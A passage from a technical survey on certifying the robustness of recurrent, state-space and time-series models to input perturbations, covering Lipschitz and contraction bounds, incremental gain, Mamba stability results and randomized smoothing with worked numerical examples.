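The newer methods mostly prove more about networks of a similar size. The longest sequences, at 45 pen strokes, were tested on plain networks, where the ordinary proof failed on all 50 inputs at some point in the tested range of ε. With 128 tanh units, splitting made the proof succeed on only one of them. The 2025 and 2026 image experiments on LSTMs use at most 7 steps, half as many as POPQORN attempted in 2019. A window of 100 sensor readings is much longer than any sequence in the table, although each reading has far fewer features than a slice of an image.

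To handle longer sequences, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, instead compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input. They do this by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. They report that on a simulated system of several tanks, the bounds stayed reasonably tight as the sequences grew, and that adding known limits on the inputs improved them only modestly. This kind of bound holds for all inputs and all ε, so computing a radius from it needs no bisection. But it has to allow for the steepest region of the network even if the input in question is far from that region.

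Their results also show that errors in the initial hidden state can matter more than people often assume, for instance in a controller that restarts its model frequently. One more term accounts for such errors in the bound for plain recurrent networks. If h_0 may be wrong by up to ε_0, the rival's lead can grow by a further ε_0‖Λ_1 W_h‖_q, and the verifier must also widen the limits on all later states.

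## Computing the radius from how quickly the model forgets a disturbance

Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute one Lipschitz constant for the response of the whole sequence model. A cruder calculation uses two numbers that describe a single update of the hidden state. The first limits how much of an existing disturbance remains after the update, and the second limits how much new disturbance the update adds. If old disturbances fade fast enough, the total disturbance stays bounded however long the sequence is.

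### The geometric series

Write the update as h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t). The contraction factor λ and the input slope κ are numbers such that, for all hidden states h and h′ and all inputs x and x′,

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖ and ‖F(h, x) − F(h, x′)‖ ≤ κ‖x − x′‖.

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so in a plain recurrent network one can use the norm of W_h for λ and the norm of W_x for κ. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, by Liu, Amini and colleagues, calls a network stable if λ is below 1 and derives a bound for stable networks when every input step may be perturbed.

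Let e_t be the distance between the hidden states of the original and the perturbed run after step t. Both runs start from the same state, so e_0 = 0. At step t, the change of input moves the new state by at most κε, and the difference already present moves it by at most λe_{t−1}. Therefore

e_t ≤ κε + λe_{t−1},

which gives e_1 ≤ κε, then e_2 ≤ (1 + λ)κε, and after T steps

e_T ≤ κε(1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1)) = κε(1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ).

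If λ is below 1, the right side stays below κε/(1 − λ) for every T. If λ is 1, the sum in brackets is T. The derivation also holds for λ above 1, but then the bound grows exponentially with the length.

Write G for the gain, κ(1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1)). The margin over a rival j is (w_y − w_j) · h_T plus a constant, where w_y and w_j are the rows of the readout matrix W_o for the predicted class and the rival. By Hölder's inequality it can fall by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖Gε, with the norm of the rows dual to the one used for hidden states. The certified radius is therefore

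ε = margin / (G ‖w_y − w_j‖),

or the smallest such value if there are several rivals. As with other global Lipschitz bounds, this takes one run of the model and no bisection.

The table uses κ = 1, a margin of 2 and ‖w_y − w_j‖ = 1.

| λ | Gain, 100 steps | Radius, 10 steps | Radius, 100 steps | Radius, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
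| 1.05 | 2,610 | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |

Over 10 steps, the three networks' certified radii differ by a factor of two. Over 100 steps, the first network's radius is ten times the pump sensor's error limit of 0.02, the second's equals the limit, and the third's is too small to cover it.

A change of size a at a single step s moves the state by at most κa at that step. Each of the T − s later steps multiplies the difference by at most λ, so the final state moves by at most κaλ^(T−s). With λ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the certified single-step radius is 2 for the last reading, 5.2 for the tenth from last and about 68,000 for the first. With λ = 1.05, the radius is still 2 for the last reading but 0.016 for the first.

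These certified radii combine into the every-step radius by the resistor formula from the linear case. The formula works here because λ and κ hold for all hidden states and inputs, including those altered by perturbations at other steps, but it fails for exact radii of neural networks.

### Class scores or probabilities

Liu and colleagues extend the bound through the softmax and compare class probabilities instead of scores. For K classes, they use 1/√K as the Lipschitz constant of softmax, citing a post on Mathematics Stack Exchange. This constant is too small when there are more than four classes.

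To check it, suppose two classes have probabilities close to 1/2 and all others have probabilities close to 0. Raising one of the two leading scores by a small amount t and lowering the other by t changes their probabilities by about t/2 and −t/2, so the slope in this direction is close to 1/2, whatever K is. No direction has a slope above 1/2. The matrix of slopes has entries p_i(1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, so the absolute values in row i add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. For a symmetric matrix, the largest such sum bounds the slope under the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms. The correct constant is therefore 1/2, and 1/√K is too small for every K above 4.

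For example, suppose two of ten classes have a score of 10 and the other eight have a score of 0. Raising one of the two leading scores by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the vector of probabilities by 0.070 in the 2-norm. If the constant were 1/√10, the vector could move by at most 0.045.

The error affects the radius that Liu and colleagues report for one class of handwritten digits, where they say the classification is guaranteed for every-step changes below 0.0886. Replacing 1/√10 with 1/2 reduces this to 0.056, provided that the rest of the calculation is right. They could easily have missed the error in their experiment, which added the same constant to every input feature at every step. This tests one direction out of very many, and the stable network made no mistakes in that direction until well beyond 0.0886. Both radii measure changes in the features that an image network,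 VGG-19, produces from each glimpse of the digit, not changes in pixel brightness.

Working directly with scores avoids the softmax and gives a larger radius. With two classes and a margin of m, the probabilities differ by tanh(m/2). Using probabilities and the correct constant certifies changes to the score vector of up to √2 tanh(m/2) in the 2-norm. Using scores certifies m/√2, which is never smaller. For a margin of 10, the two values are 1.41 and 7.07. They differ this much because softmax is nearly flat where the prediction is confident, but the probability bound applies the global constant of 1/2 everywhere.

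The 2022 work also computes one radius for each class, set by the least confident of the correctly classified training sequences in that class. A new sequence gets a guarantee only if it lies within that radius of one of those training sequences. The formula above uses the new sequence's own margin, so each input gets its own radius and does not have to be near a training sequence.

### What contraction costs

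A network that forgets disturbances also forgets information. Suppose two sequences differ only at step 1, by an amount a, and must receive different labels. Their final states differ by at most κaλ^(T−1), so their two margins add up to at most ‖w_y − w_j‖κaλ^(T−1), and the smaller margin is at most half of this. Putting it into the formula for the radius cancels both κ and the readout norm:

ε ≤ (a/2) · λ^(T−1) / (1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1)).

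The method cannot certify a radius larger than this for at least one of the two sequences, however large the network's input and readout weights are. With 100 steps, the limit is 0.005a for λ = 1 and 0.0000015a for λ = 0.9. A radius of almost a/2 is possible for this task, since the two every-step sets don't meet until ε reaches a/2. A small λ is therefore a poor choice for a classifier whose output depends on how a long recording began, but it suits tasks in which the last few dozen readings decide the output.

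In an LSTM, the conflict appears at the forget gate. Liu and colleagues enforce contraction by placing a limit on the recurrent weights that depends on 1 − f, where f is the forget gate's largest value. If the gate can reach 0.95, an entry of the cell state can persist for about 20 steps, but the norm of the gate's own recurrent weights must stay below 0.0025, so the gate can hardly respond to the hidden state.

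The contraction condition changed accuracy little on the two tasks tested. The digit classifier reached between 94.0% and 95.1% with it, depending on a training setting, and 94.6% without it. On aerial maps with clouds, accuracy was 77.2% with the condition and 77.6% without it. In both tasks a robot pieces an image together from glimpses, which may not need a long memory. The unconstrained digit network made fewer mistakes than the constrained one once the added constant exceeded about 0.2, so contraction improved the guarantee for small changes without making the network more robust to large ones.

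### Global and local constants

Because λ and κ are global constants, they can be far too conservative for a particular input. For example, the network h_t = tanh(1.5h_{t−1} + x_t) has one hidden unit. If its clean inputs are zero and its state starts at 0.859, the state stays there unless disturbed. The global contraction factor is 1.5, which gives a gain of about 8 × 10¹⁷ over 100 steps.

Now let every input vary between −0.1 and 0.1. The state cannot fall below 0.80, because tanh(1.5 × 0.80 − 0.1) is slightly above 0.80. While the state stays in this range, the slope of tanh is at most 0.36. The local constants are therefore λ = 0.54 and κ = 0.36, and the gain is at most 0.78 for every sequence length. The certificate guarantees that the state moves by at most 0.078, and the true maximum is about 0.058.

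The relaxations used in bound propagation can supply such ranges for larger networks. The constants then depend on ε again, so finding the radius requires bisection. Global constants avoid this work, which matters if a device has to compute a certificate for each prediction in real time.

Summarizing the model with two constants, λ and κ, also discards the relations between hidden units. In the two-unit linear recurrence used earlier to show the weakness of intervals, λ and κ are both 1 under the ∞-norm, and the readout row (1, −1) has a dual norm of 2. The geometric series therefore certifies a radius of only 1/(2T), which is slightly smaller than the radius from intervals and far below the exact radius of 1.

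The choice of norm for the hidden state can matter as much as the weights. Consider u_t = 0.5u_{t−1} + 2v_{t−1} and v_t = 0.5v_{t−1}. Both units eventually decay, but the ∞-norm gives a contraction factor of 2.5. Replacing v by a variable ten times as large changes the coefficient 2 to 0.2 and reduces the factor to 0.7, but it also makes an input that enters through v count ten times as much in κ. More generally, one can measure the difference between two states as √((h − h′)ᵀP(h − h′)) and search for a positive definite P that makes the final bound small.

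### Incremental gain and the factor √T

Recurrent equilibrium networks are recurrent models that find their internal activations at each step by solving an equation in which the activations appear on both sides. Their designers can choose the weights so that a limit on the incremental gain holds by construction. If two runs start from the same state, with inputs x_t and x′_t and outputs y_t and y′_t, a gain of γ means that

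‖y_1 − y′_1‖² + … + ‖y_T − y′_T‖² ≤ γ² (‖x_1 − x′_1‖² + … + ‖x_T − x′_T‖²)

for every T, with all norms 2-norms. Engineers call such a sum of squares the energy of a signal. The gain is incremental because it compares two runs instead of comparing one run with zero.

If every input step may change by up to ε, the sum on the right can reach Tε². The inequality does not exclude the possibility that all the output energy arrives at the last step, so it only implies

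‖y_T − y′_T‖ ≤ γ√T ε.

If the last output contains the class scores, the certified whole-sequence radius is margin/(√2 γ). The usual division by √T then gives the certified every-step radius, margin/(√2 γ√T).

In a contracting model, this conversion can give a much looser bound. For y_t = 0.9y_{t−1} + x_t, the smallest γ that holds for all sequence lengths is 10. With 100 steps, the energy bound allows the last output to move by 10 × √100 × ε = 100ε, while the geometric series limits the movement to 10ε.

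The loss disappears if the property concerns the outputs at all steps together. Dividing both sides of the inequality by T shows that the root-mean-square change of the outputs is at most γε. For a model that estimates a machine's condition at every reading, an incremental gain limits the typical error along the sequence without a factor of √T, although a limit on the largest single error still needs that factor.

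Humphries and Midgley (2026) note in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that published incremental gains for gated networks contain the factor 1/(1 − λ), where λ is a contraction bound that includes an upper limit on the forget gate. This is the same factor as in the geometric series, and it grows without limit as the gate approaches 1.

### Selective state-space models

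In a linear state-space model, h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t, the norm of A is a valid contraction factor and the geometric series applies directly. Selective models such as Mamba are harder to analyze because they compute a time scale Δ_t from the current input, and Δ_t determines how much of the old state is kept at that step. A perturbed input therefore changes how quickly the model forgets as well as what the state contains. Several recent papers prove that such models are stable in some sense, but they perturb different quantities, and none of the results below provides a classification or forecast radius for a complete model.

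*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024), by Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, proves that the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which neighbouring hidden states separate, is never positive. According to Humphries and Midgley, the proof perturbs the hidden state but keeps the time scales and the input and output matrices at their original values, so it leaves out how an altered input would change them. The result also allows an exponent of zero, which is compatible with λ = 1, for which the gain grows in proportion to T.

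Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, separate the input into a signal that selects the matrices A, B and C and a signal that drives the state. They prove that, if a certain condition holds for every selectable A, the size of the hidden state stays below a decaying multiple of its initial size plus a term that depends on the largest driving input. This result bounds the state in a single run, but computing a radius requires a bound on the distance between two runs.

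In Mamba, the same input drives the state and determines the selection signal, so perturbing it also changes A and B. This adds terms to the equation for the difference between the two runs' states, and the theorem does not cover them. If the selection signal were the same in both runs, that difference would obey the same linear equation as the states, driven by the difference between the inputs, and the theorem would give the distance.

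Zubić and Scaramuzza also tested whether better internal stability helps in practice. They added a training penalty for violating a related condition, that the Mamba recurrence generates no energy of its own, and trained forecasters on seven data sets with four forecast horizons each. They then corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, masked blocks or amplitude shifts, or by holding the last value constant.

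| Average over corrupted inputs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of the condition | 0.02345 | 0.00512 |
| Largest norm of the hidden state | 0.26651 | 0.25588 |
| Mean squared forecast error | 0.70808 | 0.70809 |

The violations fell by 78%, but the forecast error did not improve. On clean inputs it was about 0.386 with or without the penalty. Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest that the rest of the network, with its normalisation, bypass connections and second forecasting branch, absorbs much of the effect. In a related run the network gave the Mamba branch an average weight of only about 0.31, which fits this explanation. The penalty may also have improved a quantity with little bearing on sensitivity, since a smaller hidden state does not necessarily respond less to a change in input. The test measured average error under five artificial corruptions, so it does not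 show the worst case.

*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, perturbs the input and lets the time scales change in response. It covers one layer without normalisation, for inputs in a known bounded set. Its bound on the effect of a perturbation grows linearly with the sequence length, as the gain does when λ = 1. Humphries and Midgley attribute this growth to the bound measuring a change of time scale as the difference between two values of Δ_t. A positive lower limit on Δ_t would stop the growth, but in one of their trained models the limit they could prove was only about 10⁻²¹.

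They measure the change as a ratio instead. Each hidden unit in their model follows

h_t = r_t h_{t−1} + (1 − r_t)c_t, with r_t = e^(−aΔ_t),

where a is a fixed positive decay rate, r_t is the share of the old state that survives, and c_t is the value towards which the input pulls the unit. Suppose the time scales of two runs differ by at most a factor of e^ρ at every step, the values of c_t differ by at most η, and those in the perturbed run never exceed M in size. The surviving shares then differ by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − r_t), and if the perturbed run starts from a state no larger than M, the distance between the runs satisfies

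e_t ≤ r_t e_{t−1} + (1 − r_t)E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The right side is a weighted average of e_{t−1} and E, so if both runs start from the same state, the distance never exceeds E at any sequence length. The geometric series fails in this case because it bounds forgetting and new disturbance separately, and r_t can come arbitrarily close to 1. The weighted average avoids this problem because a step that forgets little also adds little new disturbance. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 at every length. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose distance approaches 0.10 under the same limits, so any valid bound based only on M, η and ρ must be at least 0.10, about half of this one.

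To apply this result, they let every entry of the normalised input to one Mamba block change by at most δ at every position, and bound the change in the block's output. This is an every-step set under the ∞-norm, but it lies inside the model. They trained small two-block forecasters on one day of order-book data from a stock exchange. For the first block of one model, an output change of at most 0.1 requires a δ of about 10⁻⁸. Across all the blocks, the proven sensitivity was between 306,000 and 3.2 million times the largest that gradient attacks found. When Humphries and Midgley instead followed the perturbation around a particular input, the bound was at most 12.7 times the attack's result. Most of the looseness thus comes from requiring one bound for all inputs. (All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, which a computer does not provide.)

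They do not extend the bounds to the complete forecaster, so they do not obtain a radius for the forecast. Extending them would require a bound for the normalisation before each block. In one of the models, normalisation amplified small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 at the inputs that occurred, but by about 653 at an input whose entries are all equal. A global certificate would have to allow for the larger factor in every block. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026), which uses Mamba to predict the behaviour of a controlled system, outlines how to derive a local Lipschitz bound for a whole network by bounding each operation in turn. It leaves the full stability analysis to future work.

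## Computing the radius by adding noise and voting

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, unlike bound propagation and contraction, which require analyzing its internal calculations. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that this changes the system only before the first layer and after the last, so it works with almost any architecture.

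The certificate applies only to the voting classifier. An engineer who deploys the network without the noise and the vote has no guarantee.

### The vote and its radius

Treat the sequence as one vector of Td numbers, and add independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every entry. Let p be the probability that the network assigns the noisy sequence to class A. If p exceeds 1/2, the vote returns A for every change whose 2-norm is below

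R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee of this kind. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof uses only one fact about the network, which is that A's share at x is p. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Suppose an adversary could choose any network for which A's share at x is p. To minimise A's share at x + δ, the adversary would assign A to the points whose likelihood falls by the largest factor when the centre moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, no other choice gives A a lower share at x + δ. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in this form in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations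 via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.

For two normal distributions with the same spread, the relative likelihood depends only on the position along δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards this boundary by ‖δ‖₂ leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which exceeds 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. In the example, a change of norm 0.5 can lower A's share from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst.

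The formula for R assigns all remaining votes to a single rival class. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes this as a simpler but slightly looser version of the full bound, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), where p′ is the strongest rival's share of the votes. The difference matters when there are many classes. With p = 0.4 and p′ = 0.1, the simple formula certifies nothing, while the full bound gives a radius of 0.51σ.

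Delattre and colleagues also replace the majority vote with an arbitrary threshold τ, which changes the radius to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). Suppose the pump system reports "worn" whenever more than 10% of the votes are for "worn". With σ = 0.5, a window with 99% of its votes for "worn" then has a radius of 1.80. A window with 99% for "healthy" has a radius of 0.52, because the "healthy" share cannot fall below 90%. This trade is sensible if a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm.

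### From R to an every-step radius

By the inclusions between the radii, the certificate covers a change at every step with 2-norm up to R/√T. If each of the d features can change by up to ε at every step, the largest change to the long vector has norm √(Td) ε, so the certificate covers ε up to R/√(Td). The values for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 are as follows.

| Input | What ε limits | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
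| 100 steps | 2-norm of each step | 0.116 |
| 1,000 steps | 2-norm of each step | 0.037 |
| 100 steps of 3 features | each feature | 0.067 |

Covering errors of up to 0.02 in each of the pump's 100 readings requires R = 0.2. At p = 0.99, this takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.086, about four times the sensor's error limit. In general, σ has to be √(Td) ε / Φ⁻¹(p), so longer sequences need more noise for the same tolerance per reading.

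Whether the network tolerates this noise depends on how it uses the sequence. Suppose the classifier compares the average of T readings with a threshold, and the average is m below it. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of only σ/√T, so p = Φ(m√T/σ), R = m√T and the converted radius is m, which is the exact every-step radius. For a classifier that uses only the last reading, the converted radius is too small by a factor of √T, as in the earlier linear example.

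The averaging classifier also shows that, with equal normal noise, no formula based on p alone can certify an ∞-norm radius larger than R/√(Td). Its boundary is perpendicular to the change that moves every entry by ε in the same direction, which is the worst case in the proof. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) cites earlier work showing that smoothing has fundamental limitations for higher norms such as the ∞-norm.

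On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy for changes with a 2-norm below 0.5, and they knew of no other certified defence that was feasible on that dataset. A photograph of the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 0.0013 at every value, which is a third of one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255.

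Entries that the attacker cannot change, such as padding, need no noise and don't count towards Td. For a window with 60 readings and 40 padded steps, the divisor is therefore √60 rather than √100.

### The ceiling set by sampling

The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from n noisy copies. The formula must then use a lower confidence bound in place of p, and this bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α. If 990 of 1,000 votes are for A and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.976. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.99, whereas the raw vote share would give 1.16.

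Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If p were α^(1/n), all n votes would agree with probability α, so α^(1/n) is the highest lower bound on p that n votes can support. This limits the radius for every network and input. The table uses α = 0.001, and its last column uses σ = 0.5.

| Unanimous votes | Bound on p | Largest R | Largest ε, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ | 0.091 |
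| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.123 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.160 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.191 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.217 |

Doubling the ceiling from 3.81σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ votes, so the practical way to certify larger changes is to increase σ, which makes the network's task harder. Ordinary networks do poorly on noisy inputs, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the usual remedy is to train them with the same kind of noise.

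Certified accuracy may be low for reasons other than a small n. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies detectors of malicious network traffic from 200 samples. Robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points, and the paper takes this as a sign that the confidence bound is conservative. But the attacks were designed against a different model, and the robustness figure excludes inputs that the detector misclassified without any attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. Either could account for much of the gap. Repeating the certification with 10,000 samples would show how much the bound contributes.

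A more consistent network also raises p. Self-ensemble smoothing, proposed for time-series classifiers, makes several randomised versions of each noisy copy, for example by masking different parts, and averages a single network's scores over them to get that copy's vote. Suppose the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 1, a variance of 0.25 from the smoothing noise and another 0.25 from the masks. R is then 1.41σ. Averaging over five independent masks reduces the variance from the masks to 0.05 and increases R to 1.83σ. The variance from the smoothing noise is unchanged, and each vote now takes five runs of the network.

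### Different noise for different steps and features

Equal noise on every entry certifies a round region, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other shapes. The simplest variation gives entry i its own standard deviation σ_i. Dividing each entry by its σ_i makes the noise equal again, so the same proof certifies all changes with

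(δ_1/σ_1)² + (δ_2/σ_2)² + … < Φ⁻¹(p)².

The guarantee covers separate tolerances ε_i if the condition holds with every δ_i at its limit. One natural choice is to make σ_i proportional to ε_i. For the pump's vibration sensor (limit 0.02 units) and thermometer (limit 2 °C), with 100 steps and p = 0.99, this choice requires noise with standard deviations of 0.12 units and 12 °C. Adding equal noise to both sensors after standardisation would require 0.24 units and 9 °C. Which is better depends on which sensor the network relies on.

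For a linear margin the best choice has a formula. If the margin is m and entry i has weight w_i, the noise gives the margin a standard deviation of √(Σ σ_i² w_i²), and the condition becomes

√(Σ σ_i² w_i²) · √(Σ ε_i²/σ_i²) < m.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at least Σ ε_i|w_i|, with equality if σ_i² is proportional to ε_i/|w_i|. Since Σ ε_i|w_i| < m is the exact condition for robustness to these tolerances, the conversion does not make the smoothing condition stricter than necessary when the noise is chosen this way.

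For the earlier classifier of 100 readings, whose weights shrink by a factor of 0.9 for each step back in time, adding equal noise to every reading certifies an every-step radius of 0.044. The best choice of noise levels certifies the exact radius, 0.1. This choice adds about 184 times as much noise to the first reading as to the last, which does little harm because the classifier hardly uses the first reading. For a real network, one could try noise that increases towards the past. The noise levels must be fixed in advance because the proof assumes the same noise around the original and altered sequences. If the levels depended on the input, an attacker could change them by changing the input.

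The noise can also be correlated across steps. If the only disturbance is a constant offset, the system can add the same random number to all readings in a copy. The vote's result then stays the same for any offset below σΦ⁻¹(p), with no division by √T, because the perturbation set has only one dimension.

Some sequences contain discrete entries as well as continuous ones, such as a machine's operating mode. Delattre and colleagues smooth these inputs by replacing discrete entries at random and adding normal noise to the continuous ones. They prove that one cannot certify the two parts separately and combine the results, because the worst-case network may depend on both parts together. Their joint certificate gives the largest continuous change that is safe for a given number of discrete changes. Computing it requires finding the worst discrete change, but the calculation for each possible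 discrete change reduces to finding a single threshold.

### Attackers who react to the noise

The proof assumes that δ is fixed before the system draws the noise, which may be false on a live channel. For example, a controller might add noise to each reading once and then set a valve. The valve's position reveals something about the noise in the earlier readings, and an attacker can use this to choose the next change. δ_2 then depends on the noise at step 1, so the altered noisy readings no longer follow a normal distribution around one fixed sequence, and the proof's comparison of two normal distributions fails.

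Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, repaired the proof for agents that choose an action at every step and collect rewards. The agent adds normal noise to each observation as it arrives. The attacker may react to everything that has happened so far, but the 2-norm of all the changes together must not exceed a budget B. Let p be the probability that a run without an attacker has some property, such as a total reward above a threshold. Under any such attack, the probability is still at least

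Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same expression as for a fixed perturbation. The proof has three steps:

1. An attacker who makes random choices can be replaced by one who follows a fixed rule and is at least as effective, because some outcome of the random choices must be at least as bad for the agent as the average.
2. In the worst case the attacker spends the whole budget, because a larger shift can only lower the bound.
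3. Consider the last two steps at which the attacker spends anything. Once the history before them is given, the remaining budget is a fixed number, and for normal noise the worst-case probability depends on the size of a shift but not on its direction. Moving the whole remaining budget to the earlier of the two steps therefore leaves the worst case unchanged. Repeating this moves everything to step 1.

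The attacker now acts before seeing any noise, so the ordinary proof applies. Reacting to the noise may help the attacker against a particular agent, but it does not lower the worst-case bound. The bound is tight because a game that ends after one step can reach it.

An every-step limit ε corresponds to B = ε√T. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed probabilities are as follows.

| Steps | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
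|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on four tasks, using 10,000 runs to estimate each guarantee. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and in a version of Pong that ends after one point (typically about 100 steps), the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent obtained under attack. For full games of Pong, they report that the certificates do not scale with the length of the game, which is what the formula suggests. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow, but smoothed agents are hard to attack, so it is unclear whether the certificates are loose or the attacks were weak.

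A certificate for the whole run also allows the smoothed agent to change some of its actions under attack, as long as the total reward stays high enough. With separate certificates for each action, a single uncertified action out of 100 removes the guarantee on the total reward.

A deterministic model needs no repair, because its outputs contain no hidden randomness and the every-step set includes the altered sequence however the attacker chose the changes. The only complication arises when the model's outputs influence later readings, because changing an output then also changes the unaltered sequence around which the certificate was computed. This cannot happen when every output along the way has its own certificate, because the attack then never changes an output.

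### Sliding windows

Many monitoring systems run indefinitely but use only the last w readings for each prediction. A guarantee for such a system should not weaken as the stream gets longer. The 2023 work on sliding windows by Kumar and colleagues provides one for average performance. The system adds noise to each item of the stream and makes each prediction from a single noisy copy, so it runs the network no more often than before. If the changes have an average 2-norm of at most ε per item, the average accuracy falls by at most

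w · erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function and erf(ε/(2√2 σ)) is the largest amount by which moving the noise by ε can change the probability of any event. The proof replaces the w items in a window by their altered versions one at a time and adds up the changes. The length of the stream does not appear in the result.

The experiments used windows of two items. For spoken keywords, an item was a slice of 4,000 audio samples, and σ went up to 0.8. At that noise level, changes with an average norm of 0.2 per slice can lower the average accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. However, the attacker can choose when these errors occur, so a pump monitor could satisfy the guarantee and still miss the hour in which the pump fails.

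For longer windows, the factor w makes the bound useless. With w = 100 and ε = 0.1σ, the bound permits accuracy to fall by 399 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues note that they have not proved the bound tight, and treating the window as one vector gives a much tighter one. If every item changes by at most ε, the window changes by at most √w ε, so the accuracy of each prediction falls by at most erf(√w ε/(2√2 σ)), which is 38 percentage points in the same example.

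Both arguments treat the altered items as fixed before the system draws the noise. If the attacker can see earlier predictions, the simplest protection is to draw new noise for every window. The earlier predictions then contain no information about the new noise, so the ordinary proof applies to each prediction, including one made by vote. If the system instead keeps the noise it added to each item, the 2021 theorem applies to one window at a time with B = √w ε, provided the attack does not influence later unaltered readings. A prediction that is correct with probability p without an attack is then correct with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √w ε/σ) under attack, however long the stream has been running.

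The guarantee is weaker if a system runs, for example, 1,000 noisy copies of a recurrent network side by side and publishes the current vote after every reading. The theorem still bounds the probability that each copy votes correctly, but the attacker's changes now depend on the noise in all the copies, so the copies' votes are no longer independent. A high average share of correct votes therefore gives less confidence that the majority is correct.

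### Forecasts and anomaly scores

A forecast is a number, so there is no vote to take. The system can instead return the median of the forecasts for many noisy copies. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use a bound of this kind for anomaly scores, and it applies to any real-valued output. If the 2-norm of the change is at most r, the median for the altered sequence lies between two percentiles of the outputs for the original one, those at

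Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ).

Suppose a network estimates a component's remaining useful life from 100 readings, each of which may be off by up to 0.02, so r is 0.2. With σ = 0.5, these errors cannot move the median estimate outside the range between the 34th and 66th percentiles of the noisy estimates. For 1,000 readings, the range widens to the 10th and 90th percentiles. These percentiles have to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. With 1,000 copies of the 100 readings, taking roughly the 300th and 700th of the sorted estimates as the limits gives 99.9% confidence in each.

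Medians are more practical than means here because a bound on the mean requires known limits on the output and can be very loose if a few values are extreme. Adding more noise moves the two percentiles closer to the middle but also spreads out the forecasts, so it does not necessarily narrow the range. For a linear forecaster with weights w, these effects cancel, and the limits are r‖w‖₂ above and below the median for every σ. If a forecast covers several future steps, each step has its own range, and the chance that any range is wrong is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. For 24 steps with a failure probability of 0.1% each, this chance is at most 2.4%.

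### Time warping

Timing errors can change many readings a lot even when the signal's shape hardly changes. Dynamic time warping is a distance that allows for this. It pairs the readings of two sequences in order, matching first with first and last with last. Each reading must appear in at least one pair and may appear in several. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between paired readings, using the pairing that makes this sum smallest. For example, the sequences 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 have a 2-norm distance of 1.41 but a warping distance of 0. In practice, paired readings may be at most a few steps apart.

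Liu and colleagues present the first certificate for the warping distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. They use the percentile bound to find a 2-norm radius r within which the median score stays on the same side of the threshold. They then look for a warping distance e such that every sequence within e of the original is also within r of it in the 2-norm.

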